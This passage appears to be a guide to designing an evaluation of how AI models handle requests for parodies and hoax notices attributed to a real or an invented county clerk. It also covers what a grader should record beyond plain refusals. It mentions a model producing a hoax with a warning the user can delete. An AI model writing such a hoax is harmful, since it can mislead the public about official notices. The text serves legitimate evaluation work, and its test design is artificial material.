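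To test the effect of names, testers could make half the notices come from a real county clerk and half from an invented one, which turns four versions into eight. A model with a rule against parodying real public figures would refuse the real clerk's parody and write the invented clerk's, whether or not the user supplied a draft. Running all eight versions with and without the company's system prompt would help show whether the rule comes from that prompt or from training.

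The grader should record more than whether the model refused. A model might write the parody and add "AI-generated" at the bottom, offer to make the hoax obviously fictional, or produce the hoax with a warning that the user can delete. A grader that only checks for refusals would put at least two of these answers in the same category, even though they are the ones on which a disclosure rule and a rule against harm differ most.
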